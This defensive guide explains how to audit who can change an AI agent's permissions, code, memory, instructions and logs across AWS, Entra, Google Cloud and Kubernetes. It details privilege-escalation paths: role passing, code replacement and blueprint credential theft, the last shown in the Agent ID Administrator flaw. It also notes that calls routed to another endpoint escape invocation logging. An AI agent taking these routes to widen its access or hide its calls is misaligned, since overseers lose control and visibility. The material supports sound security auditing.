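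The inventory should list the agent itself as a principal that can change its memory, and name the sources of text that can influence what it saves. A reviewer also has to read the stored entries, because the store's permissions don't show whether an entry is false. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's initial memory. The hash would help a company confirm that it has restored a clean copy, but would be less useful for spotting tampering, because ordinary use also changes the memory and therefore the hash.

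### Instructions and logs

Some companies keep an agent's instructions in the same repository as its code, where an edit may need a colleague's approval. Others keep them in a separate cloud service. Shparaga points out that editing a prompt stored in Bedrock does not redeploy the application, so monitoring that tracks deployments can miss the change. If several agents share one prompt, a single edit changes them all. The inventory should record where the agent fetches its instructions, as well as who can edit the copy in the repository.

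Logging settings give the agent no new power, but without logs a reviewer may be unable to tell what a change did. Bedrock can record each request to a model and the model's reply. This logging is off by default, and a company sets it separately for each account and geographic region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. One operation changes the setting and another deletes it. A separate permission allows someone to delete stored logs, even while logging stays on.

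The log also omits calls that don't go through one particular Bedrock endpoint, the address to which programs send requests. A developer could therefore keep an agent's calls out of the log by editing the agent's code to use a different endpoint, even without permission to change the logging settings.

### Signs that something is missing

**Behaviour that no listed item explains** suggests the list is incomplete. If every listed policy permits a $700 refund but the agent keeps refusing one, the cause may be an unlisted guardrail, a stored memory or an edited instruction. A repeated pattern is better evidence than a single strange answer, because language models sometimes behave oddly for no traceable reason. Katmor recommends comparing what the company approved an agent to do with what it does.

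In February 2025, Grok temporarily refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found an instruction to ignore such sources in Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets the public read. An xAI co-founder told them that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). A list of Grok's accounts and permissions would not have explained the refusals, because they came from the system prompt.

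**Credentials without an owner** may belong to an agent that everybody has forgotten. A reviewer can find them by getting a list of keys from the systems that issue them and matching it against the list of agents. An agent with neither a key nor a role of its own is probably using a person's account, in which case anyone who can reset that person's password belongs in the inventory.

Forgotten agents appear to be common. The security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 19% had keys in their configuration that never expired. Some of the inactive agents may run only once a quarter, and Arrakis's customers may not be typical. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that when an agent falls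 out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Arrakis also found agents connected to services outside their listed integrations.

When **several agents share one role**, an inventory that considers only one of them is incomplete. If the refund agent shares its role with an agent that writes product descriptions, anyone who can edit the second agent's code can use the refund agent's permissions, so the refund agent's inventory has to include those people. Bedrock's log records the role and session name for each call, which may not be enough to tell the two agents apart.

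Roles can become shared through ordinary reuse. Sonrai describes a hypothetical agent that one team builds to answer questions about internal policies, with access to sensitive personnel files. Another team later gives it permission to change the company's network, and nobody removes its original permissions. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns of a more gradual version, where staff respond to each "access denied" error by adding a permission, without asking whether the agent should have that access.

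Some items are missing from the list because nobody deliberately created them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an AWS starter toolkit automatically creates an agent's container image store and an execution role with broad permissions across the account. The developer who ran the toolkit may not know about either. A reviewer should therefore start from the roles and images in the account, and use the agent's design documents only to check the list.

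## Finding who can change an agent's permissions in AWS

In AWS, most of what an agent can do depends on its execution role, so the search for its modifiers starts there. Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on AgentCore, and its refund tool is a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. A reviewer with read access can use one operation, GetAccountAuthorizationDetails, to retrieve every user, group, role and policy in the account and see how they relate. The reviewer then answers four questions about the role, in this order:

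1. Who can edit its permission policies or attach new ones?
2. Who can edit its trust policy?
3. Who can replace the code that runs under it?
4. Who can create credentials for the people and programs found so far?

Each answer comes from searching the account's policies for a few operations. Each operation appears in a policy with its service's name, as in "iam:PutRolePolicy".

| Question | Operation | What it lets someone do | What the permission applies to | Does AWS label it "Permissions management"? |
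|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PutRolePolicy | Write a policy into the role itself | A role | Yes |
| 1 | AttachRolePolicy | Attach a separate policy to the role | A role | Yes |
| 1 | CreatePolicyVersion | Rewrite a separate policy | A policy | Yes |
| 1 | SetDefaultPolicyVersion | Choose which stored version of a policy applies | A policy | Yes |
| 2 | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | Rewrite the trust policy | A role | Yes |
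| 3 | UpdateFunctionCode | Replace a Lambda function's code | A function | No |
| 3 | UpdateAgentRuntime | Replace an AgentCore agent's code | An agent | No |
| 4 | CreateAccessKey | Issue a new key for a user | A user | No |

A search for the label in the last column would miss some of these operations. AWS gives only the general label "Write" to CreateAccessKey, AddUserToGroup and CreateLoginProfile, which sets a user's password. The permissions label is even less useful for AgentCore. In AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore*, the only operation with that label synchronises a gateway's tools. UpdatePolicy, which could raise the shop's refund limit, is labelled "Write".

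### Who can edit the role's policies

A role's permission policies can be inline or managed. An inline policy is part of the role, and PutRolePolicy writes one. A managed policy is a separate document that several roles can share. Someone who can call SetDefaultPolicyVersion can change the agent's permissions without writing anything new, by switching a managed policy back to an older version that may have given the agent access to the whole order database.

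The reviewer has to search for statements that mention the refund agent's role and for statements that mention each managed policy attached to it. Permission to use PutRolePolicy or AttachRolePolicy is granted on a role, but permission to use CreatePolicyVersion is granted on a policy, so a search for the role alone will miss everyone who can rewrite one of those managed policies. The search should also include DeleteRolePolicy and DetachRolePolicy, because the policy they remove may deny the agent some action.

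Conditions on a grant may restrict less than they seem to. AWS publishes a sample policy for staff who want AgentCore's web console to create execution roles for them. It lets them attach a policy to an agent's default role only if the policy's name starts with a certain phrase. But it also lets them create policies with such names, and it doesn't limit what those policies allow. Unless another rule stops them, these staff could write a policy that allows everything and attach it to an existing agent's default role.

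The UpdateAssumeRolePolicy operation changes a role's trust policy. Someone who uses it to add his own user in the same account needs no other permission to take on the role. If the trust policy names only the account, he also needs a policy of his own that allows him to take on the role. The reviewer should also read the current trust policy. The refund agent's role should trust only the AgentCore service. If the policy also names a developer, perhaps in an entry left over from testing, that developer can already use the agent's permissions directly.

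### Who can replace the code

Someone who replaces the code that runs under a role can use the role's permissions without editing any policy. The operation for doing this is UpdateFunctionCode for the refund tool and UpdateAgentRuntime for the agent. AWS pairs UpdateAgentRuntime with a second permission, iam:PassRole. A person who has only UpdateAgentRuntime may be unable to complete an update, but still belongs on the list because they would need only one more permission. The reviewer should also ask who can write to the places the code comes from, such as the store that holds the agent's container image.

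This question became more important for Lambda in August 2026, when AWS (2026) released role manager, which creates roles automatically when a customer sets up certain services in the web console. It is on by default in some new accounts. AWS cannot know in advance what a customer's code will need, so role manager gives a new Lambda function a role with the PowerUserAccess policy. According to AWS, this policy allows access to AWS services in general, but not the management of IAM, the organisation or account settings.

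That exclusion does not protect the refund agent. Suppose a junior developer can edit a function that resizes product photos, and role manager created the function's role. UpdatePolicy belongs to AgentCore and UpdateFunctionCode belongs to Lambda, so PowerUserAccess covers both. The developer could rewrite the photo function to raise the refund limit or replace the refund tool's code, and is therefore an indirect modifier of the agent.

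AWS recommends turning role manager off and narrowing the permissions of its roles before an application goes live. Each role that role manager creates includes a record of the template it came from. AWS also logs the creation as an AcquireRole event in CloudTrail, its record of operations in an account. Role manager sometimes reuses an existing role that fits, so several functions may share one.

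### Who can create credentials

After listing the users and roles that can change the agent, the reviewer needs to find who can issue the passwords or keys those users sign in with. A help-desk employee who can call CreateAccessKey for an engineer's user can do whatever the engineer can. Many companies let staff create their own keys, which is harmless. Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings*, part of the documentation of a free policy scanner, identifies the danger as creating a key for a different user, so the reviewer has to check which users each grant covers.

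For each role on the list, the reviewer reads the trust policy to see who can assume the role. Many companies assign roles to staff through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for employee sign-in. In August 2026, AWS added account access manager, which lets administrators assign an account's roles to Identity Center users and groups (AWS, 2026). An administrator who controls these assignments could give himself the engineer's role.

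The account's root user, which has full access, also belongs on the list. AWS's *Permissions required to access IAM resources* says this user can administer credentials and IAM resources without restriction, so anyone who can sign in as root or recover its password can change the agent.

The reviewer then asks the same questions about each new name until a round produces nobody new. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a set of deliberately insecure AWS environments, shows why one round is not enough. In one environment, a user can take on a first role, the first role can take on a second, and the second can take on a third. Only the third role has direct access to a file store, but the user and the other two roles can reach the files through it. Commercial tools, including the one described in SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), can trace such chains automatically.

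### How AWS combines policies

The people on this list are still only candidates, because AWS may refuse an operation that one of their policies allows. AWS has nine types of policy, and several can apply to one request. The most important for this review are:

- An *identity policy*, which belongs to a user, group or role and grants permissions.
- A *permissions boundary*, which caps the permissions of one user or role.
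- A *service control policy*, which an organisation uses to limit every principal in one or more of its accounts.

Boundaries and service control policies grant nothing themselves. If a boundary allows PutRolePolicy, the user still needs an identity policy that allows it too.

AWS (2025) describes how it reaches a decision. It starts from the assumption that a request is refused, unless it comes from the root user. It then looks through all the policies that apply for a statement that explicitly denies the request, and one such statement is enough to refuse it. If there is none, the service control policies must allow the request, then an identity policy, then the boundary if there is one. Some sessions also have a policy of their own, which must allow the request as well. For a resource without its own policy, this comes to:

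allowed = (I ∩ B ∩ S) − D

I is everything that the principal's identity policies allow, including the policies attached to its groups. B is what the boundary allows, S is what the service control policies allow, and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. Organisations can also set resource control policies, which work like service control policies but limit what anyone can do to the resources in an account.

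Suppose a contractor works under a role whose identity policy allows PutRolePolicy on every role in the account. His role also has a permissions boundary that allows only reading logs and running test functions. The identity policy alone would let him give the refund agent any permission, but AWS refuses every attempt because the boundary doesn't allow PutRolePolicy.

An explicit denial can also cancel a grant, but it has to cover indirect routes to the agent too. Suppose the contractor has no boundary, and the shop relies on a service control policy that denies any change to the refund agent's role. He can no longer edit that role, but he can still edit his own, so he could add the UpdateFunctionCode permission to it and then rewrite the refund tool.

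The reviewer should keep a blocked grant on the list and note what blocks it. Anyone who can delete the contractor's boundary can make his grant work again, so that person is an indirect modifier even if the contractor is not. (Boundaries can also help a company delegate work safely, since they limit what new roles can do.)

Policies attached to resources are an exception to the formula. If a file store's own policy gives an individual user in the same account access, that user can open the files even if neither his identity policies nor his boundary mentions them. An explicit denial would still stop him, so denying access protects the files better than leaving them out of the boundary.

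With this many rules, working out each case by hand is slow. The AWS operation SimulatePrincipalPolicy tests whether a principal's policies would allow an operation, without carrying it out. It only covers the operations and conditions that the reviewer enters, so it is better for checking whether a particular principal can change the agent's permissions than for finding principals that can.

### The right to pass a role

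Someone who can't change the refund agent's role or the code that already runs under it may still be able to attach the role to new code of their own. This requires the iam:PassRole permission.

An AWS service that acts on a customer's behalf needs a role, and the iam:PassRole permission determines which roles a person may give it. AWS checks for this permission when someone creates a resource with a role or gives an existing resource a new one. There is no separate PassRole operation. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* gives the example of a developer who creates a Lambda function with a role. The developer needs both CreateFunction and iam:PassRole for that role, and AWS refuses the request if either is missing.

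The role's trust policy must also allow the service to use it, and the role must be in the same account as the person who passes it. Someone in another account would need an additional role that links the two accounts.

The iam:PassRole permission is harmless on its own. Someone who holds only this permission has no resource to attach a role to, and it does not let them assume the role themselves or see its credentials.

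Permission to pass a role becomes powerful when the same person can also use a service that runs code. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no access to file storage. If she can pass a role with that access to a service, the service can work with the files on her behalf. If the service also runs code she writes, she can decide exactly what happens to the files. She never takes on the role, so a list of who can take it on would not include her.

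In AgentCore, an AWS service for agents, a person needs iam:PassRole, among other permissions, to create an agent, a gateway, a browser or a code interpreter, which is a tool that runs code for an agent. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* shows how someone could use a code interpreter to gain access to new roles, much as they already could with Lambda and EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines.

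The ready-made AWS policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess allows every AgentCore operation and, according to AWS, lets its holders pass any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name to the agent service. If the refund agent's role has such a name, anyone with this policy could create a second agent, write its code and run it with the refund agent's permissions.

The role's trust policy may not prevent this. AWS's sample policy covers any AgentCore resource in the customer's account and region, which would include the second agent.

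If the second agent uses the refund agent's role, it still has to go through the gateway to pay a refund, so the $1,000 limit holds. But the gateway has its own execution role, which it may use to call the refund tool. If that role has a similar name and trust policy, someone could pass it to an agent that calls the tool directly, without the limit. The reviewer should therefore look for people who can pass either role.

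For each grant of iam:PassRole, the reviewer should write down which roles it covers, which services may receive them and whether the holder can create or change anything in those services. The iam:PassedToService condition can limit a grant to one service. Tags, the labels that customers put on resources, are not a reliable way to limit who can pass a role, and AWS warns against using them for this.

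Passing a role produces no CloudTrail entry of its own, so to find out who has already passed one, the reviewer has to look in CloudTrail for the creation or update of the resource that received it. For example, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a detection rule from the log-analysis software company Elastic, checks every five minutes for new AgentCore resources with a role attached.

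### Catalogues of escalation paths

The contractor who edits his own role and the person who runs new code under the refund agent's role both follow an *escalation path*, a sequence of permitted steps that gives a principal permissions it was not meant to have. Security researchers have collected these paths in AWS since 2018, when Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs described 21 of them. By 2021, a practice environment called IAM Vulnerable covered 31.

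In December 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presented a public catalogue with 65 paths. It sorts them into five categories:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-escalation | A principal changes its own permissions | CreatePolicyVersion on a policy that applies to the principal |
| Principal access | It gains access to another principal without running code | CreateAccessKey for another user |
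| New PassRole | It creates a resource that runs code and passes a role to it | iam:PassRole with permission to start a virtual machine |
| Existing PassRole | It changes a resource that already has a role | UpdateFunctionCode |
| Credential access | It reads something that may contain credentials | Listing Lambda functions, whose settings sometimes include keys |

At launch the last category was empty, because Datadog had not decided whether it belonged in the catalogue. A reviewer who relies on the catalogue alone could overlook people with read-only permissions. The distinction between the two PassRole categories matters because PowerUserAccess does not include iam:PassRole, so a reviewer who looks only for that permission would not notice that the photo function's role can rewrite the refund tool.

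For each path, the catalogue separates the permissions that a person needs from the prerequisites, the other things that must be true of the account. Datadog illustrates the difference with someone who has UpdateFunctionCode for every Lambda function:

- If the account has no functions, the permission is useless.
- If no function has a role, the person can replace code but gains no new permissions.
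- If no function's role has administrative permissions, the person cannot become an administrator directly in this way, though the functions' roles may still be useful.
- If nothing runs the function, the new code never runs.

Someone with both UpdateFunctionCode and InvokeFunction can replace a function's code and run it himself, without waiting for something else to invoke it. Datadog lists this as a separate path. In the shop's account, UpdateFunctionCode alone is enough to change refunds. The refund tool already exists, its role allows it to pay customers, and the gateway runs it for every approved refund, so any replacement code would run at the next one.

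Datadog also checked which free, open-source tools could detect each path. Of the 65 paths, 27 (42%) were not found by any tool it evaluated. That percentage is a share of the catalogue's entries, which count variants separately, not of the paths in a typical account. Still, a clean scan is weak evidence that an account has no escalation paths.

The catalogue still had 65 entries in January 2026, according to Art and Maher (2026), in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*. In June its creator, Seth Art, gave the fwd:cloudsec talk *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026) on using AI to find more than a dozen new paths, with a test for each to rule out any that the AI had made up. The catalogue has probably grown since January, so 65 is best treated as a minimum.

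A later comparison found large differences between tools. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), written by the developer of cloud-audit, tested that scanner and four others on an account with 57 paths. Cloud-audit found 53, Prowler 37, Cloudsplaining 20, PMapper 19 and CloudFox 4. CloudFox's low score is not surprising, because it is mainly a tool for exploring an account. The developer points out that 25 of the paths came from cloud-audit's own catalogue. Of the other 32, Prowler found 31 and cloud-audit 28. Only cloud-audit detected the path that passes a role to a new Bedrock agent, and that path was one of the 25 from its catalogue.

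Even a tool that finds every path it looks for may miss people who can change an agent's permissions. Cloud-audit does not report someone who can use AttachRolePolicy or PutRolePolicy on a role unless that person can also take on the role. This rule suits a search for people who can gain permissions for themselves, but it leaves out a person who cannot take on the refund agent's role and can still use PutRolePolicy to change what the agent may do. The clerk or an incoming email may then prompt the agent to use its new permissions. PMapper looks for principals that can become administrators, but the refund agent's role can pay customers without being an administrator's role.

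The reviewer may also need to follow up on a scanner's output. Prowler, for example, reports which policies allow escalation but not who has them. Scanners are a useful check on the four questions, as long as the reviewer also looks up everyone who can modify this particular role.

### Errors that leave people off the list

A text search of policies can miss permissions granted through wildcards. For example, a policy can grant "iam:*" (every IAM operation) on the resource "*" (everything in the account). Its holder can change the agent's role, but a search for "PutRolePolicy" or the role's name would not find the statement. Partial wildcards, such as one that matches roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in their names, cause the same problem. Wildcard grants also apply to matching roles created later, so their holders can have the power to change a new agent's permissions as soon as it is created.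 The reviewer needs to use a tool that expands wildcards or read every statement that contains one.

Another error is to overlook that a managed policy can be attached to several roles. Suppose the refund agent shares a policy with an agent that writes product descriptions, and the marketing team's developer can edit that policy. If she adds access to customer records so that her agent can quote reviews, the refund agent gets the same access, and she may not know that the refund agent exists. ListEntitiesForPolicy lists every user, group and role that has a given policy, and the reviewer should run it for each managed policy on the agent's role.

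Only AWS can edit the managed policies it maintains, and its changes take effect for everyone who has the policy. AWS's change log lists seven updates to BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess between September 2025 and September 2026. An old review may therefore understate what the policy's holders can do, even if the customer has changed nothing.

Deployment roles are perhaps the easiest to forget, because no employee uses them for daily work. AgentCore's command-line tool deploys agents through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates and updates resources from a template. According to AWS, the identity that runs the tool needs permission to create, update and delete the project's resources, which can include creating and passing roles. That identity may also take on separate deployment roles set up when the account first used the tool. AWS advises customers to use broad deployment permissions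 only for development and testing, and to write narrower policies for production.

If the shop has not done so, its deployment role may be able to replace the refund agent's code, policies and execution role in one run. The deployment role belongs on the list of modifiers, along with everyone who can assume it, edit the template or start a deployment. Some of these people may have no AWS account because they work only in the code repository.

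## Finding who can change an agent's identity in Microsoft Entra, Google Cloud and Kubernetes

A reviewer can ask the same questions about these systems as about an AWS role, but each system keeps the answers in a different place. In Microsoft Entra, anyone who can add a credential for an agent can act as that agent, so a reviewer starts with the object that holds the credentials. In Google Cloud, an agent's permissions are in the policies of the resources it uses and of the projects and folders that contain them. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on a group of machines, keeps permissions in roles. Unlike the other two, it normally stops people from granting permissions they lack.

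### Applications and service principals in Entra

Registering an ordinary application in Entra creates a service principal, which signs in and holds permissions, and an *application object*, which is the app's general definition. An app that ten companies use has one application object, in its developer's directory, and a separate service principal in each company's directory. Microsoft calls each of these directories a tenant.

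If the shop's refund agent signs in as an ordinary application, three kinds of principal can change its identity:

- **Owners** of the application or its service principal, who can manage that one object.
- **Holders of certain directory roles.** An Application Administrator can manage every application in the tenant, according to Microsoft.
- **Other applications with high-impact Graph permissions.** Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs read and change a tenant's data. An application with the permission Application.ReadWrite.All can manage all the others.

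Any of them can add a credential to the application and then sign in as it. An application can have several credentials at once, so the old one still works. If someone resets an employee's password, she will notice that she can't sign in, but nothing stops working when someone adds a second credential to an agent's application.

### Blueprints and agent identities

Entra also has identities made specifically for agents, which split these functions among more objects. Microsoft describes an *agent identity blueprint* as a template from which a company creates agents of the same type.

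| Object | What it is | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The template, similar to an application object | The credentials, and a list of permissions that agents may inherit |
| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's representative in one tenant | Permissions that an administrator has granted for agents to inherit |
| Agent identity | The service principal that an agent normally acts under | The agent's own roles and permissions |
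| Agent user | An optional user account, for agents that need one | Permissions like those of an employee |

An agent identity has no credential of its own. The blueprint signs in and obtains a token for one of its agents. The agent identity then exchanges this token for a second one that gives access to the files or service it needs. If the shop has created its refund agent and three others from one blueprint, someone who adds a key to that blueprint can act as all four. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports failed attempts to add credentials directly to an agent identity and to a blueprint principal.

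The blueprint also affects what its agents may do. An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows agents to inherit it and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. For permissions over Microsoft Graph and similar services, this gives:

effective = D ∪ (A ∩ G)

D is the set of permissions granted directly to the agent identity, A is the set the blueprint allows its agents to inherit, and G is the set granted to the blueprint principal. Inherited permissions don't appear when a reviewer looks up the agent identity. The refund agent might seem able to read only one mailbox when it can also read every employee's profile, so the reviewer has to look up the agent identity, the blueprint and the blueprint principal.

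Compass Security also found that a blueprint principal can always create new agent identities, even if neither the web portal nor Graph lists that permission. Disabling a misused agent is therefore not enough if someone still has a key to its blueprint, because they could create another agent that inherits the same permissions.

### Who can change a blueprint

Compass Security ran about 460 tests of who can change these objects, combining different roles, owners, sponsors and Graph permissions with 14 actions such as adding a secret. Only 60 attempts succeeded. Those on the blueprint matter most, since it holds the credentials:

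| Principal | Result on the blueprint |
|---|---|
| Owner of the blueprint | Could do everything tested |
| Agent ID Administrator | Could do everything tested |
| AI Administrator | Could do everything tested |
| Application with AgentIdentityBlueprint.ReadWrite.All | Could do everything tested |
| Application with AgentIdentityBlueprint.AddRemoveCreds.All | Could add credentials |
| Sponsor | Could only add other sponsors |
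| Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator | Could do nothing |

The last row might surprise a reviewer who knows Microsoft's warnings about the Application Administrator role. Holders of that role are direct modifiers of the refund agent if the shop set it up as an ordinary application. If the agent comes from a blueprint, they are not direct modifiers, but they may still be indirect ones. This is because a service principal can own a blueprint. If that service principal belongs to an ordinary application, an Application Administrator can add a credential to the application, sign in as it and use its ownership of the blueprint.

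An agent can move from one arrangement to the other. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, includes a notice that Microsoft began automatically migrating agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to the new kind of identity in September 2026. A review from summer 2026 may therefore name the wrong administrators for such an agent.

Microsoft has also expanded an existing role, AI Administrator, which covers its Copilot assistant among other things. In early 2026, Microsoft announced in *MC1245636*, a notice to customers, that holders of the role would gain permissions to manage agents and their credentials, and told companies to remove the role from anyone who shouldn't have those permissions. Asböck (2026), in *Update to the AI Administrator role in Microsoft 365*, expected the change to reach all customers by late March. An employee given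 the role in 2025 to look after Copilot could then take over every agent in the tenant, and a reviewer who checks only for new role assignments would not find her.

Custom roles are less of a problem here because Microsoft says they can't include actions for managing agent identities. The reviewer only has to look up who holds a few built-in roles. These include the two in the table and Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant.

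Owners are also fairly easy to list, because Microsoft doesn't allow groups to be owners. Guests from other companies can be owners. A blueprint doesn't need an owner, so an empty list of owners doesn't mean nobody can change it. Someone with the Agent ID Developer role automatically becomes the owner of any blueprint they create. One tenant setting lets every user create blueprints. A new blueprint is harmless while it has no permissions, but an administrator should check who owns it before granting it any.

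### From owning a blueprint to controlling a tenant

In Compass Security's first demonstration, a researcher using the account of a blueprint's owner made that account a Global Administrator. One agent made from the blueprint had a Graph permission that let it assign directory roles. The researcher added a secret to the blueprint, signed in as the agent and used its permission to assign the role to the owner's account.

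Microsoft doesn't allow agents to be Global Administrators, but this agent still gave the role to a person. Compass Security tried to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services, and Entra blocked 97. Most of the 944 it allowed are presumably harmless, but the researcher considered six of the Graph permissions dangerous. For example, Entra blocked Application.ReadWrite.All but allowed Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets an agent add credentials to other applications. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft may have changed some of these limits since.

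Agents can also hold some powerful roles. Microsoft's list of roles permitted for agents includes AI Administrator, which can change every blueprint. A reviewer who looks up who has this role may therefore find other agents.

If the shop buys an agent from a vendor, the blueprint and its credentials can stay in the vendor's tenant, while the blueprint principal and agent identities are in the shop's. Anyone at the vendor who can get the credentials can sign in as the blueprint principal, create new agents in the shop's tenant and use the inherited permissions. These people don't appear in the shop's directory. Compass Security's free tool, EntraFalcon, identifies foreign blueprints and the permissions their agents inherit.

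### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Microsoft introduced the Agent ID Administrator role in November 2025 for staff who manage agents. According to its documentation, the role applied only to objects related to agents. In April 2026, the identity security company Silverfort reported in its post *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* that people with only this role could take over service principals unrelated to agents.

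Someone with the role could make themselves an owner of almost any application's service principal, including those that run deployments or security tools. They could then add a credential and sign in as that application. Adding a credential without first becoming an owner failed. In a recorded demonstration, a test user with the role took over a service principal that was a Global Administrator.

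Silverfort thinks this happened because agent identities are a kind of service principal. The role lets its holders change the owners of agent identities and blueprint principals. If Entra checked only that the target was a service principal, and not that it belonged to an agent, the permission would also apply to ordinary applications. Microsoft's technical reference supports part of this explanation, since it lists many of a blueprint principal's properties as inherited from the general service principal type.

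However, a shared type can't be the whole cause. Microsoft also lists blueprint properties as inherited from the general application type, yet Entra blocked Silverfort's researchers when they tried to use the role to become owners of an ordinary application object. Entra evidently distinguished blueprints from other applications but did not make the same distinction for service principals. Silverfort inferred the cause from outside Microsoft, and its post includes no explanation from the company.

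Silverfort also looked at how many of its customers had something worth taking over:

- About 99% of tenants had at least one privileged service principal.
- Just over half used agent identities.
- Of those that did, almost half had more than 100.

The 99% figure suggests that where a company had assigned the Agent ID Administrator role, its holder could probably have reached a privileged application. The figures don't measure how many companies were exposed, because an attacker also needed an account with that role, and few customers had assigned it. Companies that buy identity security software may also differ from others.

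Microsoft's documentation labelled the role as privileged, but the web portal did not, so an administrator could have assigned it without much thought. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct the label.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort finds the flaw |
| 1 March | Silverfort reports it to Microsoft |
| 3 March | Microsoft opens a case |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
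| 4 April | The fix reaches pre-release, and Silverfort can no longer reproduce the flaw |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix is in place everywhere |

The fix came 44 days after the flaw was discovered, but the flaw may have existed since Microsoft introduced the role. The Hacker News reported that trying to change an ordinary service principal's owners with the role now results in a "Forbidden" error.

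Blocking new changes doesn't remove an owner or key that someone added in March. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency response team, tells organisations to search their audit logs for suspicious changes of ownership and new secrets on privileged accounts. A company that no longer has its logs from that period can still check the current owners and credentials of each privileged service principal.

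Microsoft rewrote its description of the role in June. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily record of edits, shows both versions. In the old version, the role could manage "all aspects of agents", including "agent service principals". The new version separately names the four agent objects whose full lifecycle the role manages, and adds other powers, such as permanently deleting agents and ending agent users' sign-in sessions. *Whats New* (2026), which tracks changes to the roles, showed no further revision by early September.

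The new description is more precise, but the old documentation also limited the role to agents, and that limit was not enforced. A reviewer who relied on the documentation in March would have left Agent ID Administrators off the list of people who could change an ordinary application. Because the role is so powerful, the reviewer should test the limit in a separate tenant by giving the role to a test account and trying to add an owner to an ordinary service principal.

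### Policies and inheritance in Google Cloud

Google Cloud organises resources into a hierarchy. An organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as databases and agents. Each level can have an *allow policy*, a list of roles and the principals that have them. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* explains that a resource inherits the policy of its parent and that its effective policy is the union of the two:

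effective(resource) = own(resource) ∪ effective(parent)

The permission to change an allow policy ends in "setIamPolicy". Suppose the shop's order database is in a project called "refunds", which is in a folder called "customer-service". The refund agent's access to the database could come from any of four policies, and different people may be able to edit each one:

| Level | Permission needed | What its holder can change |
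|---|---|---|
| Database | The setIamPolicy permission for that type of resource, if it has its own policy | Access to the database |
| Project | resourcemanager.projects.setIamPolicy | Access to everything in "refunds" |
| Folder | resourcemanager.folders.setIamPolicy | Access to every project in "customer-service" |
| Organisation | resourcemanager.organizations.setIamPolicy | Access to everything the company has in Google Cloud |

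A reviewer who reads only the project's policy will therefore miss the folder and organisation administrators, who can give the agent access to the database without changing that policy. Project staff can't remove that access by editing the project's policy, because the inherited grant still applies.

The search also has to cover resources the agent doesn't use yet. For example, an administrator who can change the payroll project's policy could give the refund agent access to salary records without having any rights over the agent.

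A grant can apply to an agent without naming it. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* shows how to give a role to all agents in a project, or in the whole organisation, with a single entry. Google suggests this for common permissions such as writing logs. If an administrator grants access to customer data this way, the refund agent gets access too, and a text search for the agent's identifier won't find the grant.

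Google Cloud warns that each setIamPolicy request replaces the whole policy. Staff usually read the current policy, edit a copy and send it back. One request can therefore add the refund agent to one role and remove an auditor from another, so the reviewer needs to compare complete versions of the policy to see what changed.

### Administrators who may grant only some roles

A company can limit which roles someone may grant. Google Cloud's *Set limits on granting roles* gives the example of Noam, who may grant or revoke only two roles for managing a web application. Noam has the Project IAM Admin role, with a condition that lists those two roles. Google Cloud allows his request only if every role he would grant or revoke is on the list. The list can have up to ten roles.

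The condition doesn't depend on Noam's own permissions, so he can grant either role to anyone, including himself, even if he has neither.

Noam can escape the limit if L includes a role that contains setIamPolicy, because he can give himself that role without the condition and then grant any role. He can also escape it if L includes a custom role that he can edit, because he can grant himself the role and then add setIamPolicy to it.

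In Google's second example, Lila should be able to appoint other limited administrators for her team. If she were allowed to grant the Project IAM Admin role, she could remove the condition from her own grant. Google instead recommends giving the conditional role to a group and making Lila its manager, so that she appoints people by adding them to the group. The reviewer then has to look up the group's managers, who don't appear in the project's policy.

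### Service accounts and agent identities in Google Cloud

Someone who can't change the refund agent's permissions may still be able to use them by acting as the agent. Many programs on Google Cloud run under a *service account*, an account for software. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a principal who impersonates a service account can access whatever the account can. Google presents impersonation as a way to change a user's access without changing any policies, so comparing old and new policies won't show that it has happened.

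Three permissions give someone the use of a service account in different ways:

| Permission | What its holder can do | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| iam.serviceAccounts.actAs | Attach the account to a program they deploy, if they may also deploy one | As long as the program runs |
| iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken | Mint a token, a temporary credential for the account | Until the token expires, though they can mint another |
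| iam.serviceAccountKeys.create | Create a key for the account | Usually until somebody deletes or disables the key |

The first works much like iam:PassRole in AWS. The third, permission to create a key, is the most useful to someone who expects to lose access, because the key still works after the company withdraws that permission.

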